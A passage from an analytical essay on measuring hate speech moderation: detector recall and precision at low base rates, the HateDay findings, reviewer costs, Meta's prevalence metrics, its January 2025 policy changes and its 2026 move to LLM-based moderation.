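| Audio | 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Encrypted messages | 0 | 5% | 15% |

Total recall is about 0.71 for the first mix. For the second it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0, or about 0.52. Testing the detector only on text would give 0.8 for both. Even a perfect text classifier would raise the second total only to about 0.60. A company that left out encrypted messages because it can't read them would report 0.61 for the second mix, which understates the loss.

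The shares are invented because no platform publishes the real ones, and no company can sample its encrypted messages.

### Why most flags are wrong when hate is rare

Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are hateful, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 800 posts and wrongly flags 9,990, so its precision is about 7%. On a test set where half of the posts are hateful, the same detector would have a precision of almost 99%. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of its flags on the million posts to be correct.

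In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters with real posts. They randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries from all the tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

The detectors' average precision across all models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the representative day. The table gives the percentages for Perspective API, which was usually the best detector.

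| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Representative day |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |

Average precision fell partly because hateful posts are much rarer in real data. A program that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is well over half on HateCheck and about 0.7% on an ordinary day. So the detectors did far better than chance on the real tweets, but not well enough for a platform to remove everything they flagged. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

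Offensive tweets that attacked no group made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Detectors did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. The amount of data had no significant effect. Twelve samples are not many, but the finding fits the earlier evidence that the choice of training data matters a lot. Some scores were also low because *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, which many classifiers were not trained to do. Such attacks made up 66% of the hate in the German sample.

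The detectors could read all of these typed posts in full, so the recall of 0.8 for text in the first example is generous for any platform that also needs tolerable precision. Companies' private detectors may do better than the public ones, since they can use account histories and user reports. The estimates for some countries are also rough, since the Kenyan sample, for example, contained only 31 hateful tweets.

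### How many reviewers it would take

A detector too inaccurate to remove posts can still flag posts for people to check. According to *HateDay*, moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a larger sample of 540,000 tweets from the same day. They simulated a queue that prioritized tweets that looked hateful and had already attracted likes, replies and reposts. Three moderators checked each tweet, and each moderator checked 100 tweets an hour. With the staff that Twitter later reported, the queue prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful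 tweets in six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act.

The two results are consistent once the cost per tweet is worked out. At $20 an hour, reviewing a tweet three times costs 60 cents. Reviewing 5.1 million tweets a day would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or 22% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. A budget of 1.3% of revenue would pay for about 300,000 tweets a day, or 0.6% of those in English. Most of the engagement evidently goes to a small number of tweets, so moderators who start with those can prevent a lot of exposure without reading most hateful tweets. That does little for someone who receives abuse in a reply that hardly anyone else reads.

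The simulation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that moderators recognise the hate they review and act soon after it is posted. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure what the queue prevents, but that number would not be available to a real queue until the ten minutes had passed. It covers only text, and a detector might rank memes or voice recordings much worse.

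Tonneau and colleagues also found that 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone from Twitter after five months, including those that users had deleted themselves. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, being hateful raised the chance of removal by less than 3 percentage points, compared with 29 for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hate was treated no differently from other hate, and several tweets that openly called for mass violence stayed up. Twitter changed owners during the five months, but the old moderation team remained for roughly the first month. Weak classifiers can't fully explain these results, since explicit calls for violence are among the easier posts to detect. Tonneau and colleagues blame the way platforms allocate resources, and the evidence supports that view for typed posts.

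### What proactive rate and prevalence measure

Few researchers have had access to a full day of posts, so most public figures come from the companies. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech and found about 95% of them before anyone reported them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence* (2020). Unlike recall, this proactive rate covers only content that the company acted on, so hate speech that everyone missed doesn't lower it.

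Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 50, of which software found 47 and users reported three. Its proactive rate is 94% and its recall is 5%. Facebook's results may have been similar. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that the company removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

Prevalence is more informative because it includes content that the company missed. To measure it, Facebook samples the content people see and has reviewers label it (Facebook, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, 2020). By this method, hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020. A year later the figure was 0.03% (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, 2021). Facebook (2021) credited better AI with a significant part of the decline.

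But prevalence doesn't measure recall either. If hate would have made up 0.06% of views without any moderation, a prevalence of 0.03% means moderation prevented half of those views. If it would have made up 0.3%, moderation prevented 90%. Prevalence can also fall because the feed shows hateful posts to fewer people, or because people watch more harmless videos.

Measured prevalence also depends on how content is labelled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that measured prevalence rose for nudity, violent content and bullying largely because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports. If those tools have the same weaknesses as the ones that remove content, they will miss the same coded memes, and measured prevalence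 will be lower than actual prevalence.

For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts, but doesn't break these down by text, image, video or sound. The EU's database of moderation decisions records the type of content, but it contains only what platforms acted on, so it can't show whether they miss more hate in images than in text.

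### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed its definition of hateful conduct and, separately, how actively its software searches for it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, the new rules allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for excluding them from teaching, policing and the military. The rules also no longer ban comparing people to objects or filth because of a protected characteristic.

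Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the enforcement changes. Meta now focuses its software on illegal content and severe violations, and relies more on user reports for the rest. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several reviews before removal. It had estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

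The number of posts that software removes is roughly

removals = H · c · r

where H is the number of posts that break the rules, c is the share that the software checks without waiting for a report, and r is its recall at the chosen threshold. Suppose that narrower rules cut H from 1,000 to 800, greater reliance on reports cuts c from 1 to 0.5, and a higher threshold cuts r from 0.8 to 0.6. Removals fall from 800 to 240, although the classifier is the same and no post has become harder to read.

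Facebook's removals fell sharply. It acted on 3.4 million hateful items in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Because the fall followed policy changes, it provides almost no evidence about whether Meta's technology got worse.

Meta says that prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian group, objects in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* that removals of hate speech fell by 79% with little or no effect on prevalence. It argues that either Meta had been removing posts that nobody would have seen, or prevalence doesn't capture what users see. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, points out that the new rules changed what Meta counts as a violation, so posts it used to count as hate may no longer appear in either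 the removal or the prevalence figures. A drop in mistaken removals can't explain the whole 79% fall if mistakes made up only 10% to 20% of removals.

The Online Hate Prevention Institute also wants Meta to report views of hateful material per person instead of tiny percentages. It calculates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see such material about 577,000 times a year, or nearly six times each. It then puts the worldwide total at 5.8 billion views, but nearly six views for each of three billion users would be more than 17 billion. Either total is consistent with a very low prevalence.

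The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, posted in the six months before and after Meta reduced content moderation. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025.

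Both claims could be true, because comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. CCDH used GPT models to label the comments, with an accuracy of about 79%, but similar errors in both periods wouldn't by themselves produce a fourfold rise. A bigger problem is that the second period also covered the start of a new presidency, when people may have been angrier. Without a similar platform that kept its rules, the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from that anger and how much from weaker moderation.

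Greater reliance on user reports also makes it important that Meta acts on them. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram through the ordinary reporting system. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The League chose the items and used its own judgement of what broke the rules, but the test suggests that user reports are a poor substitute for automatic detection.

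### From human reviewers to AI

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use fewer outside moderators and rely more on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June the models had replaced half of human review requests, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

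In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages, and that they are better at interpreting changing slang, code words and emoji. People still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

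These could be gains for the kinds of hate that older classifiers misread. But the detailed results Meta published concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. Finding 10% more than human reviewers did also means little without knowing how much the reviewers missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures cover all policies, and a company can raise precision by removing only the clearest cases. Meta gives no matching figure for recall.

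Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that the company had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejects this. A single fault in an automated system can also affect many posts. Meta acknowledged that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI to sort posts and leaving the decisions to people. In the tweets they tested, GPT-5.1 found much of the hate only by also flagging many harmless tweets. This is a reason for caution about full automation, but they tested the model without giving it examples or the surrounding conversation, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

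Civil liberties groups worry mainly about wrongful removal, but they disagree about Meta's new rules. FIRE welcomed both the looser rules and the narrower automatic flagging. EFF also thought that less automation could reduce censorship, citing a 2020 document in which software for detecting terrorist content in Arabic was wrong 77% of the time. But it condemned the new rules on LGBTQ+ people. Writing for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that companies should automate removals only where they have good reason to trust the accuracy, and should give users a clear way to get help. They also oppose laws that would force platforms to automate. In *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, ECNL complains that companies have adopted language models without any known systematic assessment of the effects on human rights.

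CyberWell, which campaigns against antisemitism, told the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions that large language models could check more content and free human moderators for harder cases (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). But it doubts that the models can reliably interpret codes, jokes and disclaimers, or enforce rules equally in comments, usernames and audio. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust, in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". To recognise the video as hate speech, a detector would have to combine the picture, the number on the screen and the pun.

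For some communities, the number of local experts matters more than the choice of model. APC, an international network of civil society groups, reports in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Facebook had only two people to review Sinhala content around the time of the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka. APC also describes a 2024 test in which investigators submitted 22 advertisements attacking Muslims, in English and four Indian languages. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes. This is one of the few tests that measure recall directly, because the investigators knew how many hateful items they had submitted. However, it is too small to give a general rate, and it tested the review of advertisements, not ordinary posts.

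### Whether detection makes people change channel

There is clear evidence that some people who spread hate adapt within a channel. Meta says that users misspell words and alter images and videos to avoid detection, though it gives no numbers. The clearest change of channel is the switch from typed text to pictures of text after the Christchurch attack. That was a response to a block on particular content, so it doesn't show that ordinary users switch when a classifier improves, although people who want to spread hate would seem to have a good reason to move from text to images, voice or encrypted chats.

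Bans can also push whole communities elsewhere. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit restricted and later banned, rebuilt it on their own website. But they were reacting to a decision about the forum, and they continued to post in text.

Weak enforcement is a reason to doubt that most of the movement to these formats is an attempt to avoid detection. If four fifths of hateful tweets were still online after five months, most of the people who wrote them had little need to hide. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Phones make it easy to record video and voice messages, and platforms promote short videos to everyone. People find memes funny and easy to share. When Messenger made encryption the default, hateful chats became unreadable to the platform along with all the others, although nobody in them had chosen to hide.

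A researcher could separate some of these causes by comparing hateful posts with harmless ones. If images grow from 20% to 40% of harmless posts and from 20% to 45% of hateful posts, the general shift toward images accounts for most of the increase among hateful posts, and detection accounts for at most about five percentage points. Those five points could also have another cause, such as the appeal of hateful memes as jokes.

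Meta's changes in January 2025 would allow a better test. If automatic detection had been pushing people from text to images, relaxing it should have led some of them to shift their hateful posts back towards text. CCDH's count of comments can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't follow the same people across formats, but Meta could check with its own records.
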